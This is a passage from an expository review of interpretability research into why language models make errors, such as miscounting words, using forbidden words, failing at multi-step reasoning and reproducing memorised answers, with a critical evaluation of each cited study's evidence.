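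Yang and colleagues found better evidence of competition by using matched prompts. In one task, the prompt lists products with their producers, and the model has to name the producer of the Bluesmobile. When one of the pairs is "Hwasong-6: North Korea", a missile and its country, the model answers "America" instead of "Dodge". The comparison prompts test the same products with the same number of pairs, but the pairs are unambiguous, such as "Gmail: Google".

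With the ambiguous pair, the heads for producers were less active and those for countries were more active. The two sets of prompts differ only in that pair, so the ambiguity is a likely cause of both changes. Ablating the heads for countries would show whether they produce the wrong answer. "America" is also a reasonable answer to a prompt that seems to ask for countries, so the failure is partly due to the prompt.

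### Counting repeated words

A narrower competition may explain why some models miscount a short list. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five models how often "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times, separated by spaces. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen2.5 models answered correctly. He concludes that the failing models count correctly internally, but a late feed-forward layer responds to the list's format and overwrites the count.

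The evidence for a correct internal count comes from a probe trained on 13 prompts, which repeat the word between 3 and 15 times. In the 1B model, the probe predicted the count almost perfectly after the first layer. But the prompts differ only in the number of repetitions, so the probe could succeed by relying on prompt length. Adding irrelevant text of varying length would separate count from length.

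The logit lens gives a more direct check by showing which number scores highest just before and after the feed-forward layer. The table lists these numbers, along with the model's answer when Venkatesh neutralises that layer. He set the output of layer 14 to zero in the 1B model and replaced the output of layer 26 in the 3B model with its average on lists of different words.

| Words in the list | 1B: before | 1B: after | 1B: answer with layer neutralised | 3B: before | 3B: after | 3B: answer with layer neutralised |
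|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 13 |

In the 1B model, the leading number before the layer is 12 for every list length, so the layer replaces one wrong number with another. Neutralising the layer never corrected a wrong answer. For eight-word lists, it changed the model's usual answer of 8, which is correct, to 7. When the list had ten words, 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens around this layer, but that is weak evidence of a correct count because the leading number never changes.

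The results for the 3B model are more favourable. Its layer 26 changes a correct 10 into 14. Neutralising the layer gave correct answers for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words, and answers that were one off for lists of 10, 12 and 15. So an approximate count seems to reach the end of the network, and the layer distorts it. The size of the repair depends on what replaces the layer's output, since setting it to zero gave a correct answer only for eight words.

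The list's format matters too, at least in the 3B model, which answered correctly each time when the words were separated by commas, line breaks or vertical bars. The number of words stayed the same, but layer 26 raised the log-odds of 14 against 10 by 1.75 with spaces and lowered them by between 2.13 and 4.13 with the other separators.

The other models don't follow the same pattern. The 1B model still answered 8 when the list had commas, but its answer did depend on the kind of item. It answered 8 for "apple", "cat", "the", "a" and "X", 10 for the digits 0 and 1, and 9 for the digit 7. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen2.5 1.5B. Its main results report 100% accuracy with commas, but an appendix says that no separator restored the right answer.

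The main limitation is that nearly every condition uses a single prompt. Venkatesh ran each one ten times, but the repeats add no information because the model always chose its most probable token. Across five wordings of the question, the 3B model answered 14 once, 8 twice, and correctly twice. In one correct case, "10" led before layer 26, as it did with the original wording, and the layer still favoured 14 by 1.06. The layer's influence alone therefore doesn't decide the answer, and an account based on the original wording may not hold for the others.

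### Forbidden words

Competition seems especially plausible when a prompt forbids the most natural answer. Rana gives Qwen2.5 7B Instruct prompts that ask for one word but rule out a particular answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The prompts include idioms, facts, common-sense questions, creative completions and surreal sentences.

The model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers when the word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more. The instruction competes with the model's learned tendency to say the word, and it fails more often when that tendency is strong.

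An instruction that halved the probability of every forbidden word would produce nearly the same rise, so the rise alone does not show that strong associations are harder to suppress. The violation rates in the five probability bands were 5.4%, 14.1%, 21.4%, 21.9% and 43.9%. The midpoints of those bands are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, so the violation rate is roughly half the original probability in every band except 60 to 80%. This comparison is approximate because the prompts may not be spread evenly within each band.

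The first version of the paper concluded that naming a word primes the model to say it, and attributed 87.5% of failures to this effect. A failure counted as priming if the model paid more attention to the named word than to "do not", or if the instruction made the word more probable. Rana had not checked how often successes met the same test. When he did for the corrected version, greater attention to the word was no more common in failures than in successes.

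Even in the first version, the difference in attention was tiny. Among prompts where the word was most probable, the named word received 20.5% of the attention to the instruction in failures and 20.0% in successes.

Rana also found several programming errors. The code had normalised the last layer's output twice, reused activity that earlier patches had altered, and left out the chat model's required input format. He reran every experiment, and some of the internal results changed a great deal.

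| Result | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in the lowest and highest probability bands | 9% and 46% | 5% and 44% |
| Last feed-forward layer's contribution to the word, failures and successes | +0.39 and +0.10 in probability | +12.43 and +9.66 in score |
| Last attention layer's contribution to the word, failures and successes | −0.13 and −0.05 in probability | −0.78 and −1.18 in score |
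| Change in the word's probability from patching any layer before 18 | −0.10 to −0.22 | Less than 0.01 either way |

In the first version, attention suppressed the forbidden word more in failures than in successes, but the feed-forward layer promoted the word almost four times as strongly in failures, which overcame the suppression. In the corrected version, attention suppresses the word less in failures than in successes, and the feed-forward layer's contribution is 29% larger in failures. The two versions use different units, so the ratios aren't directly comparable, but the difference in attention between failures and successes has reversed direction.

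The corrected contributions come only from prompts where the word originally had a probability of at least 80%. This makes the comparison fairer because the failures and successes started from similar probabilities. The feed-forward layer accounts for 2.77 of the 3.17-point difference in the word's score. However, the answer depends on the word's score relative to other words' scores, and the same layer may raise some of those too.

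Patching does little more to locate the cause, because the corrected effects are largest in the last two layers, where a patch carries over the results of nearly all the donor run's processing.

Priming may still contribute to a minority of failures, since the instruction made the word more probable about twice as often in failures as in successes. Researchers could test for priming with a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it, such as one noting that "Paris" has five letters. If naming the word is the problem, this prompt should also make the word more probable. Researchers could also forbid a category, such as city names, without naming the word. The first version recommends this but does not test it, and all the experiments use a single model.

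### Heads that support wrong steps

Some competing components may affect many different tasks. In January 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (not the group that built CORE-100) studied why models make more mistakes as problems require more steps, even when every step requires the same skill, in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*. They tested four open models that wrote out their reasoning on seven tasks, including multiplication, counting objects and tracking a long series of actions.

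A few kinds of mistake accounted for most of the errors. In the longest problems about a series of actions, for example, 78.6% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name. The researchers could therefore study single tokens instead of whole solutions. They collected right and wrong choices at the same kind of step, ablated each head in turn, and measured how much the probability of the model's choice fell.

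In Qwen2.5 7B, some attention heads mattered for every choice, right or wrong. Among the rest, the heads that most supported right choices were almost entirely different from those that most supported wrong ones. Removing any one of four heads that supported wrong choices raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. After such a removal, the heads supporting the right answer overlapped by 93.3% with those that supported right answers when the model succeeded without intervention.

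The last attention heads to influence the answer overlapped more, with six of the ten most important being the same for right and wrong choices. On failed steps, their output favoured both the wrong token and the right one. The competition therefore seems to begin earlier and remain unresolved until near the end.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because when two tokens share most of the probability, making the wrong one less likely usually makes the right one more likely. The researchers also found that the model was less certain when it made these errors, so many were probably close decisions that a small disturbance could reverse. Three of the four heads with the largest effects are in the first layer, where they work directly on the tokens, so they are unlikely to carry out a faulty reasoning step by themselves. They might, however, supply information that later layers misuse.

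The group tested the effect of ablating a single head on 100 new errors and 300 new successes from each of two tasks. The ablation repaired many of the errors and left most of the successes intact. But a general disturbance could produce the same pattern, because the model is usually more certain when it is right. Comparing errors and successes on which the model was equally uncertain would be a better test.

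Li and colleagues then used the finding to correct errors automatically. When the model seems uncertain about a token, a small second model selects three heads from a list of eight to ten. The method ablates each head separately and uses the most common answer. The table shows average accuracy over the seven tasks, including for a version in which the researchers supplied the exact error positions.

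| Model | Original | Automatic correction | Error positions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

The last column shows the results possible with perfect error detection, which no deployed system has. Supplying the error positions also reveals that the original tokens there are wrong, so any change has some chance of helping.

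A simpler correction is to exclude the model's top-ranked token and select from the rest. This helped only slightly on the series of actions and reduced accuracy on multiplication and one programming task. The ablation therefore seems to do more than promote the second-best token. But the simpler method always changes the answer, even when the model was uncertain but correct, whereas an ablation can leave a correct answer unchanged. Testing both methods only on known errors would remove this advantage of the ablation.

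The best evidence for a broad mechanism is that removing the same heads helps across tasks. A selector trained on five tasks and tested on two others chose a head whose removal repaired the error in 35.5% to 82.2% of cases, depending on the model, well above random choice. Choosing at random from the selector's short list also gave smaller accuracy gains than the selector did on the three tasks where the two were compared. Including heads from outside the list in the random baseline would show how often removing an arbitrary head repairs an error.

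### Narrow triggers and broader weaknesses

"Competition" covers several kinds of cause. The table lists what triggers each error separately from how broadly the components involved seem to act.

| Failure | What brings it on | How widely the components act | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing parentheses | Three or four open parentheses in one template | The same amplified heads work on all four tasks | Probably general, but tested narrowly |
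| Prompt wording | A strong association or an ambiguous example | The same task heads serve different wordings | Both |
| Counting repeated words | Words separated by spaces, in one model | One feed-forward layer, tested on one task | Narrow |
| Forbidden words | A word that is already very probable | The instruction is often too weak on many kinds of question | Both |
| Long chains of steps | More steps, at a few kinds of position | Some of the same heads matter across tasks | General |

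When a model is told not to use a word, the narrow association behind the failure differs from prompt to prompt. The link between France's capital and "Paris" is separate from the link between an idiom and its last word, but the same instruction has to override both. Correcting one association would leave the others in place, while a stronger response to the instruction could reduce errors on all of them. For the miscounted list, changing the separator fixes the error in Llama 3.2 3B but does not help the 1B model.

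These classifications depend on how well each study separates strong opposition to the right answer from weak support for it. The comparison of separators distinguishes the two for one layer, because the layer's contribution changes direction while the count stays the same. Yang and colleagues found both weaker support and stronger opposition when they added an ambiguous example, and Rana found both in failures on words with similar starting probabilities. The results for parentheses and long chains of steps show that changing selected heads can repair errors, but they don't show how the balance between support and opposition differs between comparable failures and successes.

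Researchers could measure the balance between competing components by recording each one's contribution to the log-odds on matched prompts. They could then use the sum of these contributions to predict how much amplifying one component or ablating another would change the log-odds. Accurate predictions on new prompts would make the evidence for competition much stronger. If the predictions fail, later layers are probably reacting to the change, as they seem to do in GPT-2 Medium, and adding up separate contributions can't explain the error.

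## Linking failures to what the model learned in training

Matched prompts and patching both examine a model after training, so they can show that GPT-2 small fails when a sentence contains "the keys", but not how training caused this. The phrase "the keys to the" may have been common in the training text, but the sensitivity could also come from how the tokenizer splits text, or from a general preference for probable words that happens to affect these sentences. Calling the error a learned association therefore requires evidence about training.

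Researchers can compare error rates with how often the relevant words or tasks appear in training text. Errors may become more common as the material becomes rarer, but rare material is often harder too, which could also explain the errors. Researchers can also train a model on examples chosen to teach it an association, then check whether the failure appears. If it does, such examples are enough to cause the failure, although the same error in an existing model may have a different cause. They can also search the training documents for text that matches the model's answer. A match shows that the model could have learned the answer from that text, but doesn't prove that it did.

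The most direct test would be to remove the training examples suspected of causing the error, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears. This is usually too expensive for a large model.

### The same procedure with common and rare shifts

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People on internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, but a shift of 12 is rare. The same procedure decodes both, and rot-12 moves each letter one place less. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that such ciphers make it possible to separate a task's difficulty from how often it appears in training text.

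*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) compared common and rare versions of the same tasks, and the five models tested at that time did much better on the common versions of at least some tasks. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. Its accuracy at decoding hidden messages ranged from 47% when the message was improbable text to 92% when it was probable text. Each letter is decoded in a separate step, so the probability of the message should not affect the accuracy of a model that simply follows the procedure.

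The choice of shift mattered less. On probable messages, o1-preview did about equally well with rot-13 and rot-12, and it did better with rot-13 only on less probable ones. It also used far more reasoning tokens for rot-12. Similarly, it used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first, a difference that could not be seen from accuracy alone, which was 99.9% for second letters and 100% for first letters.

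However, rot-13 has an advantage unrelated to frequency. Because 13 is half of 26, shifting a letter forward or back by 13 gives the same result. A model that shifts in the wrong direction will still decode rot-13 correctly but will fail on rot-12. Comparing rot-3, which is common in cipher tutorials, with rot-2 and rot-4 would avoid this problem. The evidence from sorting also avoids it. When all the words in a list began with the same letter, o1-preview was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse, although reversing may add a step.

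An advantage for rot-13 applies to one particular cipher shift. The preference for probable text is much broader and also affected o1-preview when the model decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists and swapped certain words with the ones before them. So an error can depend on training frequency without coming from a narrow association. These results are from 2024, and later reasoning models may make fewer such errors.

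### Counting words in an open training corpus

OpenAI has not published o1's training data, so the shift frequencies come from internet text in general. The OLMo models allow a closer check because their training text is public. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, another group, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), compared errors by OLMo 2 13B Instruct with word counts from Dolma 1.7, which they identify as the model's pretraining corpus.

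The STIM method takes the 20 most probable tokens at each point in the model's answer and counts how often each one follows the preceding words in the corpus. The local score is the rank correlation between the probabilities and the counts, so a score of 1 means the 20 tokens are in the same order by both measures. Two further scores count how often each token occurs together with influential words in the prompt or in the answer so far.

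Li and colleagues used a second model to find the first faulty step in each wrong answer, and GPT-4o to identify the wrong tokens in that step. The table gives OLMo 2's accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning, followed by the share of wrong tokens for which the local score was the highest of the three.

| Task | Accuracy, common inputs | Accuracy, rare inputs | Local score highest, common inputs | Local score highest, rare inputs |
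|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 82.0% | 25.6% | 67% | 47% |
| Calculating a formula | 89.8% | 39.3% | 52% | 44% |
| Counting items in a list | 43.1% | 19.2% | 52% | 66% |
| Capitalising book titles | 26.7% | 53.1% | 65% | 65% |

Frequency alone can't explain the falls in accuracy. The researchers made the inputs rarer by using larger numbers, decimals, binary and longer lists, all of which also tend to make the tasks harder. The shift ciphers largely avoid this problem, as do White and Arase's grammatical pairs, which keep the construction the same and change the words.

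The paper attributes up to 67% of wrong tokens to local memorisation, but the figures don't establish this, because one of the three scores has to be the highest for every token, even if all three are low. Correct answers can also follow common patterns. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on common inputs and lower scores only on rare inputs. Frequent continuations seem to help the model when they fit the problem and lead it to errors when they don't.

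The scores are more useful for finding errors than for explaining them. The highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong about 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token chosen at random. But wrong tokens in these tasks are often numbers. If numbers tend to have high scores anyway, the method would beat chance even if word frequency did not cause the errors.

Matched prompts could directly test whether a common phrase contributed to an error. In one wrong answer, OLMo 2 miscounts the occurrences of "pitanga" in a list as 5, using the phrase "appearing 5", which is frequent in the corpus. A researcher could replace "appearing" in the model's text with a word that "5" rarely follows, and let the model continue. If the number changes, the common phrase probably contributed to the error.

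### Planting an association

Experiments that control the training data can separate the effect of frequency from the effects of the factors that accompany it. For example, Shaib and colleagues planted syntactic templates in OLMo-2. Controlled training can also reveal effects that tests of the finished model miss.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) trained a reasoning model with 9 billion parameters on its own correct solutions to maths problems. One version trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, while others trained on each solution once or on fresh solutions. All of them then solved about 95% of new problems, the same as the original model. After further training on ordinary instructions, the version trained on repeated solutions failed on many problems it had solved before, while the others still solved them. The result recurred with new problems, a larger model and a model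 from another family.

These models were equally accurate before the later training, even though earlier training had left one of them more fragile. So two models can do equally well on a set of prompts for different reasons. The experiment also shows that the data a model is training on when a failure appears need not be the only cause, since the instructions triggered the loss but the earlier repetition had made the model vulnerable to it.

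### Tracing an answer to documents

When the training data are public, researchers can also start from a wrong answer and look for its source. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and the model's training data, and displays the matching documents within seconds. The search covers trillions of tokens, including data from the later stages of training.

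Ordinary phrases in a model's answer will match many training documents whether the answer is right or wrong. If a model recommends walking to the car wash and its phrase "only a short walk" appears in a travel guide, the guide is not necessarily the reason for the recommendation. The match would be more informative if wrong answers matched such text more often than right answers to the same question did.

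A missing match is also weak evidence, because a model can learn from a document without repeating its exact words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top of the results was 30 to 45 points lower than that of a method that compares sets of short fragments. Each changed name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share.

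*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) looked for matches between OLMo-2 32B's moral judgements in several languages and its training data. Most matches were in the reasoning around a judgement rather than the judgement itself. The paper takes this as evidence against the model repeating memorised decisions, but the evidence is limited because a verdict of a few words would rarely produce a distinctive match even if the model had memorised it.

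### Models trained on wrong answers

None of these methods shows what a learned association looks like inside the network. If memorised answers used their own components, researchers could identify a narrow association by finding those components. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether memorised answers have their own components by planting associations that each apply to a single question.

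Researchers trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks and gave 5% of the training questions wrong answers. One task was adding four-digit numbers, with false sums such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. No rule predicts these answers, so the model can only memorise them. The other task required combining two facts. For example, if Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen, then Adam's mentor has a crush on Helen.

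The addition model first learned to add. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct sum for nearly all the questions that had false answers in its training data, although it had never seen those correct sums. From about step 5,000, it began to give the false answers instead. By the end of training, it reproduced almost all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

On many questions, the model seems to calculate the correct sum before the memorised answer replaces it. Using the logit lens, Du and colleagues could read the first digit of the correct sum at layer 2 on about half of the questions with false answers, compared with about 10% for the memorised digit. At the next layer, the last in this model, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

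The researchers also compared the circuits for memorised and general answers. A circuit here is the set of components and connections that accounts for nearly all of the model's preference for an answer. The two circuits overlapped substantially, and the one for general answers seemed to be contained in the one for memorised answers. However, the model for the two-fact task has only 32 attention heads and 8 feed-forward layers, so two circuits that each recover 99% of a preference are likely to share many parts.

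Intervening on the intermediate fact gives better evidence. To answer a new question about Adam, the model needs to identify an intermediate person, Drew. It could in principle produce a memorised wrong answer directly from the question. Du and colleagues removed information about the intermediate person from the residual stream until a probe could identify that person less than 10% of the time. This made both general and memorised answers less probable, but the effect on memorised answers was smaller.

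Their controls may make this effect look more specific than it is. Each control removed one direction from the residual stream, but a linear probe that distinguishes 20 people can use up to 19 directions, and the researchers sometimes repeated the removal with new probes. Some of the damage could therefore come from removing more of the vector, which has only 256 numbers. Removing the same number of random directions would be a fairer comparison.

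Single neurons provide the clearest account of how the model stores a false sum. Nikankin and colleagues had found neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to ranges of results, and the small addition model has similar ones. One is normally active when a sum is between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The correct answer to 3,536 + 4,028 is 7,564, but the model had learned to answer 6,108. The neuron's activity on this question fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after the model memorised the false answer, while its response to other sums stayed much the same. The model stored the error as an exception in a neuron that also helps with ordinary addition.

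Du and colleagues tested this more widely by replacing the activity in higher feed-forward layers with activity from the earlier version of the model. The patch sharply reduced the memorised answers and barely affected new sums. This result and the change in the neuron are good evidence that memorisation builds on the general computation in these models. Larger models may behave differently, especially when an association comes from thousands of similar texts rather than one arbitrary answer. Du and colleagues also note that some networks memorise first and learn the general rule much later.

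### Removing rarely used weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found more separation in the weights of a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They estimated how sharply the model's prediction error, averaged over many texts, rises when its weights change in a given direction. The average error rises steeply if many texts depend on that direction, but barely rises if only a few memorised texts do, because most predictions stay the same.

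The researchers removed the flattest directions from the feed-forward weights in three layers and measured how much of the original accuracy remained.

| Ability | Share of original accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied source | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The large loss in recitation partly reflects how strict the test is. The model counted as reciting a passage only if it reproduced all of its roughly 50 tokens. If an edit left each token with a 95% chance of being right, the model would recite a 48-token passage correctly only about 8.5% of the time. But strictness can't explain the whole effect, because accuracy also fell to 16% on historical quotations, where the test required only eight tokens. For that to happen, the chance of getting each token right would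 have to drop to about 80%.

Factual recall also depended on how common the facts were. Accuracy on frequent relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78% from its original level. This result links training frequency to particular weights more directly than a comparison of error rates does. However, Merullo and colleagues ranked the relations using an indirect measure of frequency from an earlier OLMo model, not counts from the OLMo-2 corpus.

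After the edit, the model wrote the same reasoning as before for one maths problem but miscalculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic seems to rely on narrowly used weights, as Nikankin and colleagues' results would suggest, even though the calculation may not be memorised.

These findings are compatible with those of *Reason to Rote*, because Du and colleagues compared whole heads and layers, while Merullo and colleagues separated directions within the same layers. A memorised answer can use the same layers as a general one but depend more on certain directions in those layers' weights. The separation is only partial, since removing the flat directions also reduced the model's maths accuracy by about a third and made it worse at predicting ordinary text.

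Separating memorisation more cleanly during training also causes problems. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports an experiment in which repeated texts could change only one set of components and all other texts changed another set. The resulting model generalised much worse than one trained normally, and removing the components reserved for memorisation still harmed it.

### A single direction for reasoning and recall

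Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in the residual stream controls whether a model reasons or recalls. To find it, they averaged the activity at the last token of questions that need reasoning, such as "(5+2)*3", and subtracted the average for questions that need recall, such as what the capital of the USA is. To label the questions, they had GPT-4o score those in one large test by how much reasoning they need, and sorted the other tests by subject, with maths as reasoning and general knowledge as recall.

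They then added the direction to the model's activity on reasoning questions and subtracted it on recall questions. Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and test and stayed the same in the other two. Gemma 2 9B had the largest gain, from 29.2% to 44.7% on reasoning questions, but 12 of the 22 gains were below 3 percentage points.

The intervention raised accuracy from 0% to 21% on 184 questions that the model had answered wrongly and for which its activity did not match GPT-4o's label. As in Yang and colleagues' test of task heads, accuracy started at zero and so could not fall. The intervention also depends on information that the model does not have, because the researchers chose whether to add or subtract the direction according to the type of question, and tuned the strength on separate questions. Tuning a random direction in the same way would show how much of the gain is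 specific to this direction.

The direction also may not represent reasoning. It may instead reflect other differences between maths and general-knowledge questions, such as their words, numbers and subject. Hong and colleagues report that a question's position along the direction correlates strongly with GPT-4o's score, at 0.84 for Llama 3 8B. But those scores also helped sort the questions used to define the direction, so some correlation is unsurprising. A better test would use matched prompts, such as the same calculation with familiar and unfamiliar numbers.

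The study comes closest to this by comparing GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in them. When the researchers suppressed the direction, accuracy fell more on the changed problems. They suggest that the models may have seen the GSM8K problems in training and partly remember the answers. The changed problems could also be slightly harder and therefore easier to disrupt. The training data for one of the four models, OLMo2 7B, is public and could be searched for the original problems.

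Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they define memorisation as failure on changed questions, not as an effect of particular training examples. Their experiments are evidence that a broad change in activity can affect accuracy on many tests, but don't show which answers a model memorised. The results on false sums also suggest that memorised answers and general processing aren't two modes that a model switches between.

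### German articles

Grammar is a useful test of the same question, because a correct answer can come from a rule or from many memorised phrases. The German word for "the" depends on a noun's gender and its case, which marks its role in the sentence. Several combinations of gender and case use the same form.

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
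| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing*, use this overlap to test six models with up to about 3 billion parameters. They hide an article in a sentence and calculate how the model's weights would have to change to favour a different one. From many sentences with the same gender and case, they derive a single update, for example from "der" to "die" for masculine nouns in the nominative. They apply a weak version of this update and measure its effect on other combinations of gender and case. If a model uses grammatical rules, they expect the effect to stay within the original combination or spread to others with the same gender or case. If it spreads to unrelated combinations that share only the word "der", they take this as a sign of memorised associations.

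The updates often affected other combinations. The table shows four of them in GermanBERT, a small model trained on German. In the three middle columns, the correct article is "der", and each number is the percentage-point increase in the probability of the new article.

| Update, and the nouns it was for | Masculine nominative | Feminine genitive | Feminine dative | Text without articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
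| "der" to "die", masculine nominative | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| "der" to "die", feminine genitive | 0.66 | 1.85 | 1.40 | 0.18 |
| "der" to "des", masculine nominative | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "der" to "des", feminine genitive | 0.25 | 3.70 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The effects are small, partly because the researchers limited each update to avoid general damage to the model. The update from "der" to "die" for feminine genitive nouns had about twice as much effect on feminine dative nouns as on masculine nominative ones, so it spread further where the gender was the same. Both updates towards the genitive form "des" had their largest effect in the genitive. A partly general rule could produce these patterns, which don't look like the result of a simple link between two words.

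Even this comparison is uncertain, because it uses probabilities rather than log-odds. "Des" may have started out much less probable in dative sentences, which would make any increase there look smaller.

The method also makes an update likely to have some effect beyond the intended combination. It is trained to recognise which sentences call for an update, but the training doesn't penalise updates that change the model's answers elsewhere. The researchers then apply the same change to the weights for every sentence. So even if an update affects another combination, a different update might change only the intended one.

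Drechsel and colleagues found further evidence in the weights. Among the 1,000 weights that each update changes most, the largest overlap between updates for the same pair of articles averaged 75 to 90%, depending on the pair. For updates involving different articles, it averaged 38.9%. But even a model that follows a rule has to produce the chosen word, so any update that replaces "der" with "die" may have to change the weights involved in that step, whatever the gender and case. Shared weights are therefore compatible with both explanations.

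The paper's analysis describes the results as a mixture of structured generalisation and effects linked to the article's form. That is a fairer summary than its conclusion that models at least partly rely on memorised associations, because the study never varies how familiar the phrases are. Researchers could vary familiarity by testing frequent and rare nouns of the same gender. They could also introduce an invented noun with "die" in one sentence and see whether the model uses "der" with it in the dative. A model that had only memorised phrases would have no basis for choosing "der".

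### Narrow causes in shared components

If memorised and general answers share components, identifying the components involved in an error is not enough to establish whether its cause is narrow. Only one question triggers each false sum in *Reason to Rote*, but the model produces that sum with neurons it also uses to add other numbers. Ablating those neurons would harm many calculations, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence of a broad mechanism. Changing the question and checking where the error continues is still the better test of breadth.

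A failure linked to training frequency can still have a broad cause. The preference for probable text in o1-preview presumably comes from learning to predict text, yet it affects several unrelated tasks. A learned association with one phrase and a general preference for common phrases can produce the same error on that phrase. Removing the phrase from the training data should correct the error if the association caused it, but if the general preference did, the model may make the same kind of error with the next most common phrase.
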